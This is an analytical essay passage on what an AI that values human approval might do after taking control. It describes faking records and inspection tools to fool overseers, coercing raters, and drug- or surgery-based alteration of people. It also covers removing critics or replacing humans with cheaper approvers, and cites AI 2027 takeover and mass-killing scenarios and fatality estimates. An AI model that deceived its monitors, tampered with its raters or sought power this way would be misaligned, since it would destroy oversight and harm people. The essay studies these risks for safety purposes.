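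Bargaining looks more promising with an AI that values approval than with one that values land or energy, because people can supply approval without giving up anything they need to live. People could easily agree to always give the AI top marks, but they could then no longer use marks to correct it. Unless they kept another way to correct it, such as the power to shut it down, they would give up the same control they would lose in a forcible takeover.

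## Keeping people and manufacturing their approval

An AI that values the scores people enter or the beliefs they hold would still need living people to approve of it after it took control. It could get their approval by serving them honestly. Cotra writes that it could also control everything people see of its work, force them to give it high scores, or change the people themselves.

### Controlling what people see

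Magma's staff judge Alex partly from records, such as the program running on a computer cluster, fault reports, and logs of what the copies have been doing. Cotra suggests that when staff ask for these, Alex could give them complicated, impressive records that it had made up. She compares the staff's position to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set, and to a Potemkin village, where handsome house fronts have nothing behind them. She thinks this is more realistic because Alex would have written almost all of the data centre's code and designed almost all of its hardware.

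If approval means believing that the AI is doing a good job, false records that convince people of this secure their approval. They usually also work if approval means the score a rater enters, since a rater who thinks the work is good will score it highly.

How much effort deception takes depends on what the AI has to fake. A false log of what happens inside a data centre takes almost none, because people can't check it for themselves. But they can tell whether they are hungry or whether a knee still hurts. An AI that relied on false records would therefore have to supply real food and real medicine, and could limit its lies to matters that people know about only from its reports.

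The deception fails if the records contradict one another or something people can observe. In one ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, a company isolates copies of a dishonest AI and questions each of them about its past research. The copies can't coordinate their lies, so they contradict one another, and the company shuts the AI down. In the other ending, a more capable successor called Agent-5 avoids showing people faked code because the risk of detection is too high. It lets them read the real code, which they can't understand. It also builds them a tool for inspecting an AI's thoughts, which is accurate in every test but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. Maintaining this one false tool is much easier than keeping everything people see both false and consistent.

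Even so, small risks of exposure add up. If people have a 1 per cent chance each year of discovering the truth, the deception has only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If people found out after a takeover, the AI would lose their approval but still be in control, so it could try to deceive them again or turn to harsher methods.

Life under this deception might be comfortable. By 2029 in the second ending of *AI 2027*, people have cures for most diseases, a luxurious basic income and entertainment, which most of them prefer to protesting. Leaders and managers keep their jobs, but their work is a charade. The AIs in that story mainly want research and resources, and they kill almost everyone a year later. An AI that valued people's beliefs would have a reason to keep the comfortable period going, and people would have no reliable way to learn what else it was doing.

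### Coercion

Cotra suggests that if Alex values high scores from some set of people, it could eventually take those people hostage, make them enter the scores and fight off any rescuers. This would satisfy an AI that values the entered scores, but not one that values people's belief that it is doing a good job, because captives who enter top marks under threat don't believe that.

How much effort the AI would need to control its raters depends on whose scores count. Guarding and feeding twenty particular raters would be easy for an AI that had defeated everyone else, but an AI that counts everybody's scores would have to police the whole world. If the AI can create more episodes, it also gains from each extra one that somebody scores, because it adds up scores over episodes. A person who entered a score every five seconds for sixteen hours would enter 11,520 in a day. This goal would give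 the AI a reason to keep its captives alive, awake and able to type, but not to keep them free or content.

Coercion can fail because the AI still needs its captives to enter scores. They could refuse or die, and an AI that values only the original raters' scores can't replace them. Threats may also stop working on someone who expects to be a prisoner for life. An AI would therefore often do better with people who give high scores willingly, which it could arrange by deceiving them or changing what they are like.

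### Changing the people

Cotra lists ways an AI could change people's beliefs directly, including drugs, brain surgery, the techniques cults use on recruits, and genetic engineering to produce more docile people. Another is to upload people, or run their minds as software, and then edit the software. If Alex values a belief produced by a drug as much as one based on evidence, changing people would satisfy it under the belief reading, and the changed people would presumably enter high scores as well.

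Most of the work of changing people's minds comes at the start, when the AI has to learn how to do it reliably and then do it to each person. Afterwards it has no false records to maintain or prisoners to guard, so an AI with a long time horizon gains most from this approach. Genetic engineering would take about a generation to produce the first adults who approve of the AI, so it would be useless to an AI that cares only about the coming year.

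The main risk for an AI that uses drugs or surgery to win people's approval is that it might destroy the approval it values. A drug strong enough to remove all doubt might leave someone unable to judge anything, and the AI might not count that person's response as approval. It might also be unsure whether a heavily altered person is still one of the people whose approval matters to it. Surgery is hard to undo, so an AI with these doubts might prefer deception, which leaves people's minds as they are.

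People whose standards an AI has rewritten might feel well and sincerely say so. They could learn everything it had done and still approve, whereas a deceived person can object on learning the truth and a captive already objects.

### Smiles, fanatics and yes-men

This worry predates training language models on human ratings. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine achieves its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. In one of his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If its designers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. In another, a machine told to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may understand that its designers didn't intend this,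 but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what they intended.

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an AI misreading its instructions. Training could give an AI a goal with the same structure as those in his examples, if the AI came to value a reaction in people whatever caused it. The examples themselves can look dated, because his designers state a goal in words and the machine takes it too literally, whereas current language models usually interpret ordinary requests sensibly.

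Stuart Armstrong, in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, looks for a way to detect this kind of manipulation. He starts from the claim that drugs, brain surgery and extreme propaganda can give people almost any set of values. An AI that is supposed to satisfy human preferences, and can change those preferences, will then try to change them. The usual faulty version of its goal is

*R* = Σ *A(u)* · *u*, summed over every set of values *u* that a person might hold,

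where *A(u)* is 1 if the person agrees that the AI should pursue *u*, and 0 if not. The AI does best if the person agrees to whatever is easiest for it to score highly on.

For example, suppose a patient could ask the AI to cure her illness or to tidy her files, and the AI expects to score 60 on the cure and 100 on the files. It would gain 40 points by making her care about her files instead of her illness. If every score for the cure were doubled, the AI would expect 120 from it, and would instead gain 20 points by making her want the cure. If the AI had no influence over what she wanted, the doubling would not change how it acted, because it would do its best at whichever task she chose.

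Armstrong's test is based on that contrast. If small changes to the AI's goal that shouldn't matter leave people with very different values, the AI is probably manipulating them. He connects this with "optimisation power", an informal measure of how hard an agent works to steer towards a particular result. Turning someone into a fanatic for one cause takes a lot of steering, and a slight change in the AI's goal would have produced a fanatic for a different cause.

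As Armstrong points out, the test fails if the AI turns people into yes-men, who agree to anything it suggests. Yes-men are useful to the AI under many versions of its goal, so it would produce the same yes-men before and after the scores for the cure were doubled, and the test would detect nothing. This weakness is especially serious with an approval-seeking AI because it doesn't need people to believe in any particular cause, and yes-men always give it the approval it does need.

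Comparing people with how they would have turned out without the AI would identify anyone it had turned into a yes-man. But it would also identify a student whose teacher had changed her mind with good arguments, so the comparison can detect influence without showing whether it was manipulative.

### Why the goal rewards changing the judge

Approval depends both on the work and on the person judging it. Write

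*a* = *J*(*x*, *θ*),

where *x* is the result of the AI's work and *θ* is the judge's state of mind, including beliefs, feelings and standards. An AI that maximises *a* gains from anything that raises it. It can improve *x* or alter *θ*, and the formula gives it no reason to prefer one to the other except how much approval each brings and what each costs.

Suppose a rater's approval is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Improving the result would raise it by 0.1, and altering the rater would raise it by 0.4. If either action carries a penalty of 0.05 for the AI, improving the result brings a net gain of 0.05 and altering the rater brings 0.35. Altering the rater brings 0.3 more whatever the size of the penalty, as long as it is the same for both actions.

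The gap widens if the alteration lasts. Over ten similar tasks, improving the work each time gains the AI 10 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 0.5, while altering the rater gains it 10 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3.95, because the 0.05 is subtracted only once. The AI could also do both, but if the altered rater already gives full marks to everything, better work earns no more approval, and the AI loses this reason to do it.

The risk of detection can reverse the choice, as it can with other manipulation under oversight. On a single task, altering the rater brings approval of 0.9 if nobody notices and perhaps nothing if somebody does, while improving the result reliably brings 0.6. Improving the result therefore earns more approval on average if the chance of detection is above one in three. After a takeover, that chance could be close to zero, or detection could stop mattering.

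The AI would also choose to improve the result if it valued the approval the rater would have given with her original standards. Altering her would then gain it nothing, while improving the result would still gain it 0.1. The choice depends on the assumed figures too, since good work might raise approval more than altering her does, or take less effort, and the AI would then choose good work.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the idea into a standard mathematical model of decisions. In the ordinary version of the model, the AI observes the state of the world *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward from a single fixed function. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of functions *R*_θ, one for each state of mind *θ* the person could be in. The AI's action can change both the world and the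 person, according to the probability

*T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

that the world will move to *s′* and the person to *θ′*.

Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some or do nothing. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates it −100 because he still has his original outlook. Once converted, he rates each further showing +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories for *H* steps earns

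−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

This is above zero for any horizon longer than two steps, so an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible states of mind, when the AI's actions have predictable effects and the person can't change back. If the AI can get a higher average reward per step after changing the person's state of mind than it ever could without doing so, then with a long enough horizon every best plan includes making the change. The AI gives up reward once to make the change and gains from it at every later step. If it loses 50 points making the change and then gets 2 more per step, it recovers the loss after 25 steps.

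A short horizon rules out slow manipulation, but it can encourage quick manipulation. Clickbait makes people more likely to click now but less likely to trust the system later. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead would show clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead could avoid it to keep people's trust.

The usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles a goal that rewards the AI according to people's judgement at the end. Raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered them or hidden something from them. An AI with this goal would convert Bob even if it had only one step in which to act, because only the converted Bob's opinion would count. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven alternatives:

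| Whose judgement the AI serves | What it does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Converts him if the horizon is longer than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Converts him at once | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can hold people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their judgement further |
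| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost any useful action |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| One state of mind that designers choose as correct | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to make that choice |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, none of which may prefer inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

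An AI that values people's present beliefs has the first goal in the table. Serving people's original judgement can also go wrong, although it looks safer. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI encourages him to become one, and when he comes to hate the life, it keeps encouraging him because only his original wishes count. An AI that valued informed approval would serve a state of mind its designers had chosen, and it would gain nothing from people who approve of whatever it does. The designers would still have to decide what counted as manipulation.

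Mathematics alone can't settle that decision. If the conspiracy theories were exercise classes, which Bob hates until he has tried one, the AI's influence could look like a favour even though the numbers were exactly the same. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that a model that includes changes in people's preferences doesn't determine what an aligned AI should do until someone has chosen which changes count as improvements. It proposes that developers measure how their systems affect preferences over long periods, and that systems with more influence meet stricter requirements. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single definition will settle the matter, but they are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without one.

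*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the algorithms that learn from them. Researchers trained people to compare examples of behaviour according to a particular rule, which significantly shifted the preferences they gave. In a follow-up experiment, training on one task also affected preferences on a new one, though some of the shifts the researchers looked for were statistically significant only under certain conditions. The purpose was to help AI learn more accurately what people want. The results also show that people's ratings aren't a fixed standard independent of the system that learns from them.

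People can influence an AI too. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models users whose impulses conflict with their considered interests, and an algorithm that learns from how long they stay engaged. The users commit to a strategy first, and the algorithm then responds as well as it can. Users who look far enough ahead can steer it towards their true interests by giving up some enjoyment now, for example by not lingering on things they don't want more of. But this works because the algorithm has to respond to what users choose. An AI that had taken control could decide the rules of the interaction itself, or change the users until they no longer wanted to resist.

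All of this describes which actions would serve the goal. It doesn't show that an AI trained on ratings will adopt that goal or be able to alter anyone.

### How persuasive the AI would have to be

Some researchers doubt that AI could become much better than people at changing minds. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at persuading others to act against their own interests. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, on AI and the 2024 elections, argues that persuading large numbers of people is hard. Campaigns struggle to reach the audiences they want, AI does little to improve messages aimed at particular groups, and people's circumstances and culture affect their votes more than AI-generated content does.

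*AI 2027* doesn't rely on extraordinary persuasion. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligent AI could talk a typical person into betraying their country, and nothing like that happens in their scenario. They do mention games in which one player, acting as an AI, has sometimes talked another into releasing it, even though the other player only needed to keep refusing. In the scenario, Agent-5 is extremely good at ordinary office politics and lobbying. It gives better advice than anyone else and quickly produces evidence for a story that many important people already believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

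That answers the claim that an AI takeover would need something like mind control, but the argument then depends on the circumstances. The committee that Agent-5 must win over decided months earlier that things were probably fine, and it fears that China will catch up. A lobbyist's skill is enough because the AI is urging people to do what they already want. The same skill might achieve very little with a committee that was frightened of the AI and under no pressure to hurry.

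Others think an AI with somewhat more than ordinary skill at persuasion could gain a lot of power. Alex Kastner, who wrote a scenario in which a chief executive rises to political power with Agent-5's help, tentatively thinks the AI might only need to match the best human politicians, if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to the dictators of the twentieth century, who had enough power to make their subjects build weapons and infrastructure. They are weak evidence about how easily an AI could gain such power, since unusual times may explain much of their success.

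An AI may not need to lie to persuade people, either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could often get its way by stressing some evidence and leaving out other evidence. A reply to it compares such AIs to technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The writer expects much the same with AI, as long as decision makers can still understand the issues with the help of advisers who disagree with one another. In Cotra's story this protection fails because the research moves too fast for people to follow and copies of a single model do all of it.

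The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI's present limits won't last. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that claims about what it can't do no longer matter. This argument persuades only those who already accept the forecast. The prediction about persuasion can be tested more directly. In an experiment that Import AI (2026) describes, AI already raised more real money in donations than professional canvassers did.

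Limits on persuasion would protect people mainly before a takeover, when they would make it harder for an AI to gain power by persuading people. Afterwards, most of the barriers that political campaigns face would disappear, because an AI that controlled every source of news could easily reach its audience and would have no rivals to contradict it. People would only have to believe that it was doing a good job, which would be fairly easy to accept. The AI could support that belief with real food and medicine, and with false records of everything else. If some people still refused to believe it, an AI that wanted high average approval would have a reason to change them or get rid of them.

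## Removing people or replacing them with other approvers

An AI that values approval could still have reasons to get rid of people after taking control. People might threaten that control, or some of them might disapprove of the AI. Its goal might be a recorded number that no longer depends on anyone. It might also be able to make something that approves of it and uses fewer resources than people do. The threat to its control would be a reason for almost any AI that takes power, whatever its goal, while the other reasons depend on the kind of approval it values.

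### Threats and recorded numbers

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. People themselves might not threaten an AI far more capable than they are, but a rival AI they built could. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building one. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person.

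An AI that wanted people's approval would have to weigh that approval against the danger people posed to it. Suppose that everyone approves of it, but people have a 2 per cent chance each year of overthrowing it. It can expect to stay in control for about 50 years. If killing half the population cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, it could expect about 200 years of approval from half as many people, or twice the total approval. If guards reduced the risk by the same amount and everyone lived, the total would double again. These figures are invented, but they show that an AI can value people's approval and still gain by killing many of them. If it cared about average rather than total approval, it would lose nothing by halving the population.

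An AI that values only the recorded number loses nothing if everyone dies. After a takeover, it can store the highest possible number itself, and people can affect that number only by interfering with the computers that hold it. If people were too weak to interfere, the AI might leave them alone, but only while it had no better use for the land and energy they needed.

### Ten people and one critic

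An AI that wants high average approval can raise it by persuading critics or by removing them. If nine people out of ten approve, the average is 0.9. Persuading the tenth person makes it 10/10, and removing that person makes it 9/9. Both equal 1, so the AI gains as much from killing the critic as from changing their mind, and it will choose whichever is easier or safer.

Removing the critic could backfire. If one of the other nine finds out and stops approving, the average becomes 8/9, or about 0.89, which is slightly worse than before. The AI would have to hide what it had done or make sure that nobody minded.

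The AI's incentive to remove people also depends on how it counts the dead. If it averages over a fixed list of ten people and gives a dead person 0, removing the critic leaves the average at 0.9, and only persuading the critic can raise it. Training on a changing staff of raters might favour an average that leaves out the dead, because a rater who quits stops entering scores.

The same reasoning can extend to people who like the AI. If their approval ranges from 0.6 to 1, removing the least approving person raises the average until only people whose approval is 1 remain, and one such person is enough to keep the average at 1.

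An AI that wants the most total approval would rather persuade the critic than remove them, because persuasion raises the total from 9 to 10 while removal leaves it at 9. It therefore has a reason to keep even people who dislike it, as long as it might win them over and can't get more approval by using the resources that keep them alive for something else.

### Cheaper approvers

An AI that maximised total approval could probably get more approval from the resources that support people if it could make replacement approvers. These are simulated, engineered or otherwise newly made beings that approve of the AI in place of existing people. Suppose each one gives as much approval as a person but needs only a hundredth of the upkeep. The resources that support ten approving people would then support 1,000 replacements, so replacing those people would multiply total approval by 100. The AI would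 therefore have a reason to replace even people who adored it.

Doubting that a replacement's approval was worth anything wouldn't necessarily stop the AI from replacing people. Suppose that, in the AI's estimate, a replacement's approval is worth as much as a person's with probability *v*, and nothing otherwise. The resources needed to support one person would yield 1 unit of approval from that person, or an expected 100*v* units from replacements. Replacements have the higher expected value whenever *v* is above 0.01. An AI that was 98 per cent sure that only people's approval counted would still expect twice as much value from replacements.

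Soares similarly expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, and horses that nobody needs for work survive because some people like having them around. Soares argues that people would likewise be safe if an AI enjoyed having them around more than any "puppets" it could build. An AI that enjoyed people only for their approval might well prefer the puppets.

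Training may not determine whether a puppet's approval counts. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Hiscott's (2025) summary describes the book's main claim as that people will, by default, lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Soares explained one of the book's analogies on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Humans evolved a liking for sweet and fatty foods, which led our ancestors to eat healthily given the foods available, until people invented fast food and biscuits. Soares expects that small differences between what an AI pursues and what its developers want will grow in the same way once the AI has more powerful technology.

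An AI trained to delight its users would see only real users react with delight during training, so it would never have to distinguish between pleasing them and pleasing something else that reacts the same way. Later it might be able to build things that react with delight far more readily than people do. These would be substitutes for users, as biscuits are for fruit. The analogy shows how a preference can go wrong in new circumstances, but not how often this happens. Plenty of people who can easily get biscuits still eat fruit, partly because they care about their health as well as the taste. An AI that cared about its users as well as their delight might turn down the substitute.

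### Overseers whom nobody can replace

An AI that valued the approval of particular overseers would gain nothing by replacing them with other approvers. If it cared equally about twenty raters who scored its work during training, it would lose a twentieth of the approval it could get if one of them died. It would have a strong reason to keep all twenty healthy, and perhaps to stop them ageing. Everyone else would matter to it only through their effect on those twenty. If the raters would stop approving once they learned their families were dead, the AI would have to keep the families alive or lie to the raters about them.

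Even for the raters, this protection holds only if the AI values them as individuals. If it values the approval of whoever holds the job of rater, it can give the job to a different approver. If it accepts a software copy as the same person, it can keep the copy and let the original die.

The table compares what four kinds of AI would get from the same ten people. It assumes that two of the nine admirers are the named overseers, that the recorded number is already at its maximum, and that the AI doesn't reuse the resources it saves by removing the critic.

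| What the AI wants | Leave all ten alone | Persuade the critic | Remove the critic | Replace all ten with 1,000 new approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High average approval | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High total approval | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 |
| Approval from two named overseers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A high recorded number | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum | Maximum |

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

An AI may need people at first and have no use for them later, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*. By December 2027, an AI called Agent-5 might already be able to stage a coup, but people could probably still switch it off. It works through the government instead, trading favours and mostly following the rules. It would blackmail an official only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed. By waiting a few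 years, it would lose only a tiny part of the universe it could eventually reach, whereas a failed coup could stop it permanently.

In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American military leaders that China is building terrifying weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing about America. Both countries set up special zones where human workers build factories, following instructions that AIs send through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the factories are making a million robots a month. The two AIs then propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. People believe Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it actually serves a compromise between the two AIs.

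By early 2030, the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around them. Then it decides people are too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival.

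One ending of AI 2027 describes an Earth covered in datacentres and laboratories by 2035. Engineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves sit in office-like rooms all day, reading reports of what is happening and excitedly approving of everything.

These creatures are replacement approvers, but the AI behind them isn't mainly an approval-seeker. They exist because they satisfy some of the drives of Agent-4, the AI that designed Agent-5 to protect its interests. Kokotajlo and colleagues summarise those drives as continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, with almost no concern for what people want. They don't say why Agent-4 likes approval. It began as a copy of Agent-3, so it may have inherited Agent-3's strong bias towards doing what looked good to its overseers.

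In the story, people die because they are in the way of the factories, not because the creatures take fewer resources to keep. Agent-4's liking for approval might have saved them if it had wanted approval from people who already existed. An AI that valued approval above everything else would probably have made the creatures before killing everyone, so that it was never without approval. The scenario's writers aren't sure that even Agent-4 and Agent-5 would kill people. They find it quite plausible that these two AIs would care enough about people to keep almost everyone alive, perhaps in decent conditions, though with very strange lives and no power.

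### How many people a takeover would kill

Researchers who worry about an AI takeover disagree about how deadly it would be. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would, in expectation, kill about 50 per cent of people now alive, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. The 50 per cent is an average over possible outcomes, so an even chance of everyone or nobody dying would give the same figure.

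Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from the AIs' industry at about 15 per cent, and from AIs that actively want to kill people or drastically change them at about 4 per cent. He adds a 5 per cent chance of extinction from the struggle for power during the takeover, assuming industry doesn't cause it. Together these come to roughly 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects an average of about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds 0.75 × 0.35, or about 26 per cent, and brings the expected share of people killed to around half.

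Greenblatt thinks the AIs' industry would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. Their factories might boil the oceans, or the AIs might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. But keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that they would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. If they kept people only as software, they might give up about a trillionth.

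Even a very weak wish to keep people alive could therefore be enough. The AIs might have such a wish because of their training, or because they expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that some such motive is about 85 per cent likely and that, if it exists, there is about a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't be enough. The chance that a weak motive exists and saves most people from the effects of industry is then roughly 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). The motive could fail to save them if the AIs were too impatient to accept a short delay, if they were racing one another for resources, or if they never acted on something that mattered so little to them.

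Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would drive them extinct. The Sun's much larger energy supply would give it no reason to leave the biosphere alone, because it could use both. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. He also thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

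In a reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Even a tiny preference for people to live or die would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment. He thought deaths were more likely to come from conflict between AIs, because a delay of a few days hardly matters to AIs as a group but could make one of them lose a war.

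Soares answered that he thought it moderately likely an AI would care a little about something rather like humans. But he wouldn't count people as having survived if the AI had built an improved imitation of them. He compared this to people who preserve nature but change it to suit their own values, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. His objection also applies to replacement approvers, because an AI could fill the Earth with creatures that looked human and adored it even if everyone now alive were dead.

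Keeping people alive would take few resources, but that doesn't help if the AI isn't willing to use them that way. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might slightly prefer people to live and still prefer whatever else it could do with the resources, since even a billionth of all reachable galaxies might be an entire galaxy.

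Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to spend a small share of whatever the AI had. He found this kind of caring fairly natural, and said that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Later in the discussion, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something similarly bad to them, from about 25 to about 35 per cent.

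One reply to Greenblatt put expected deaths from an AI takeover at about 89 per cent of humanity. The writer thought a takeover would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone, because people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. The writer compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison shows that outcomes can cluster at the extremes, but it isn't evidence that the outcomes of AI takeovers would do the same.

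All these figures are personal judgements about misaligned AIs in general. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. Nobody in the discussion gives a separate estimate for AIs that value approval, so the percentages don't necessarily apply to them.

### What valuing approval would change

An AI that wanted the approval of everyone now alive would be much less likely to let its industry kill them. Greenblatt gives about a 30 per cent chance that AIs will have a strong motive to keep people alive, meaning one that makes up more than a thousandth of what they care about. He thinks a motive that strong would probably outweigh the reasons a weak one might fail. An AI that wanted everyone's approval would have a far stronger motive than that, because it could get nothing it wanted if they were all dead. An impatient AI would also have this motive, because it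 would want their approval this month.

If approval from replacements counts, the AI might not keep people alive even if doing so takes few resources. Suppose supporting everyone takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and spending that billionth on replacements would produce a hundred times as much approval. The increase would be tiny compared with the approval the AI already gets from the rest of its resources, but an AI that cared only about the total would still replace people.

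A risk-averse AI might still keep people. If it weren't sure that approval from replacements counted, replacing everyone could leave it with no real approval. It could guard against that by using a billionth of its resources to keep people alive.

Greenblatt thinks that training could leave an AI with strong preferences about people, because people are so prominent in training. However, he expects that an AI reflecting on its values would endorse something less specific than a concern with the state of people who are now alive. This lowers his estimate of the chance that AIs will kill or remake people to satisfy such a preference. But if an approval-seeking AI came to value the approval of any suitable mind, it would lose its special reason to keep existing people alive.

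Valuing approval could also change how many people die in the takeover itself. Suppose a bloodless plan has an 80 per cent chance of success, a plan that kills a tenth of the population has a 95 per cent chance, and failure leaves the AI with no approval. An AI that wants the most total approval from existing people would choose the lethal plan, because it would expect about 0.86 of the maximum (0.95 × 0.9) from that plan and 0.8 from the bloodless one. If the lethal plan killed a third of the population, the expected total would fall to about 0.63, and the AI would choose the bloodless plan. An AI that wanted high average approval would prefer the lethal plan in both cases, provided that the survivors still approved.

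Killing people might not improve an AI's odds of winning at all. Greenblatt points out that an AI may benefit from keeping human allies for a time. In the discussion of his notes, he argues that the killing at the end of *AI 2027* made almost no difference to whether the AI would win. He adds that mass killing earlier could have provoked a stronger response, when the AI was steadily gaining power anyway.

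An approval-seeking AI would probably be more likely than other misaligned AIs to harm people because of what it wanted from them. Greenblatt gives only about an 8 per cent chance that many people would die because of what AIs actively wanted, and he counts changing people into someone very different without their informed consent as death. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of it. He considers this unlikely for AIs in general, but an AI that valued people's good opinion could have a strong reason to do it to the people it had kept alive.

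## When an approval-seeking AI would stay helpful

An AI that wants approval has a reason to deceive, alter or replace people only if it doesn't care how it gets that approval. If it did care, it might keep serving people honestly even after they had lost the power to stop it. Satisfying the desires that are easy to meet, or keeping the AI focused on the near future, could also restrain it. But both work less well as a takeover becomes quicker and more certain, so a lasting reason to help would have to come from what the AI values.

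### Approval from people who know the truth

Suppose the AI wants informed approval, meaning the score raters would give if they knew how the work was done. Raters who believe a forged log might give the work 0.9, but they would give it 0.2 if they knew about the forgery. The AI values the work at 0.2, so it gains nothing by forging the log. Threatening or drugging the raters wouldn't help it either.

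Informed approval is hard to define exactly. Paul Christiano offers a concrete version in *Approval directed agents* (2014). The AI estimates what score between 0 and 1 an overseer, Hugh, would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano prefers hours to a very long time because long reflection could change Hugh's priorities. Hugh might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

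But a few hours may not be enough to understand work that thousands of fast copies did together. Somebody would have to brief Hugh, and his verdict could depend on the briefing. Suppose he would give a new dam 0.8 after an hour's briefing. After a day's briefing, which covers the villages the dam flooded, he would give it 0.4. After a month, when he also knows what floods used to do to the region, he would give it 0.7. None of these is obviously the informed score, and an AI free to choose the briefing would choose the one that gets 0.8. A rule for fair briefings would help, but writing one would again mean deciding what counts as manipulation.

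Ordinary training also does little to make a model value informed approval, because the ratings record what raters thought at the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, a model that sought informed approval would never tell raters a pleasing falsehood, so it would score ten points less than one that sought their actual approval.

Even an AI that valued informed approval might seek power. Carlsmith notes in his framework for AI power-seeking that hypothetical approval isn't an event in the world, so an AI can't seize it. But power may help the AI bring about a result that the hypothetical judge would want. For example, an AI might conclude that well-informed people would strongly approve of ending malaria. It could then take over laboratories and budgets, and dismiss their owners' objections as uninformed.

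How much this matters depends on what Hugh, the hypothetical judge, rates. If he rates only the result, a world without malaria might get full marks however the AI achieved it, but if he also rates the seizure of the laboratories, the plan might get 0.1.

### Judging an action before the AI takes it

Christiano's proposal makes Hugh rate actions. An approval-directed agent estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If *J* is Hugh's judgement and *θ*₀ his present state of mind, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

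E[*J*(*a*, *θ*₀)].

An AI that wants as much approval as possible later would instead maximise

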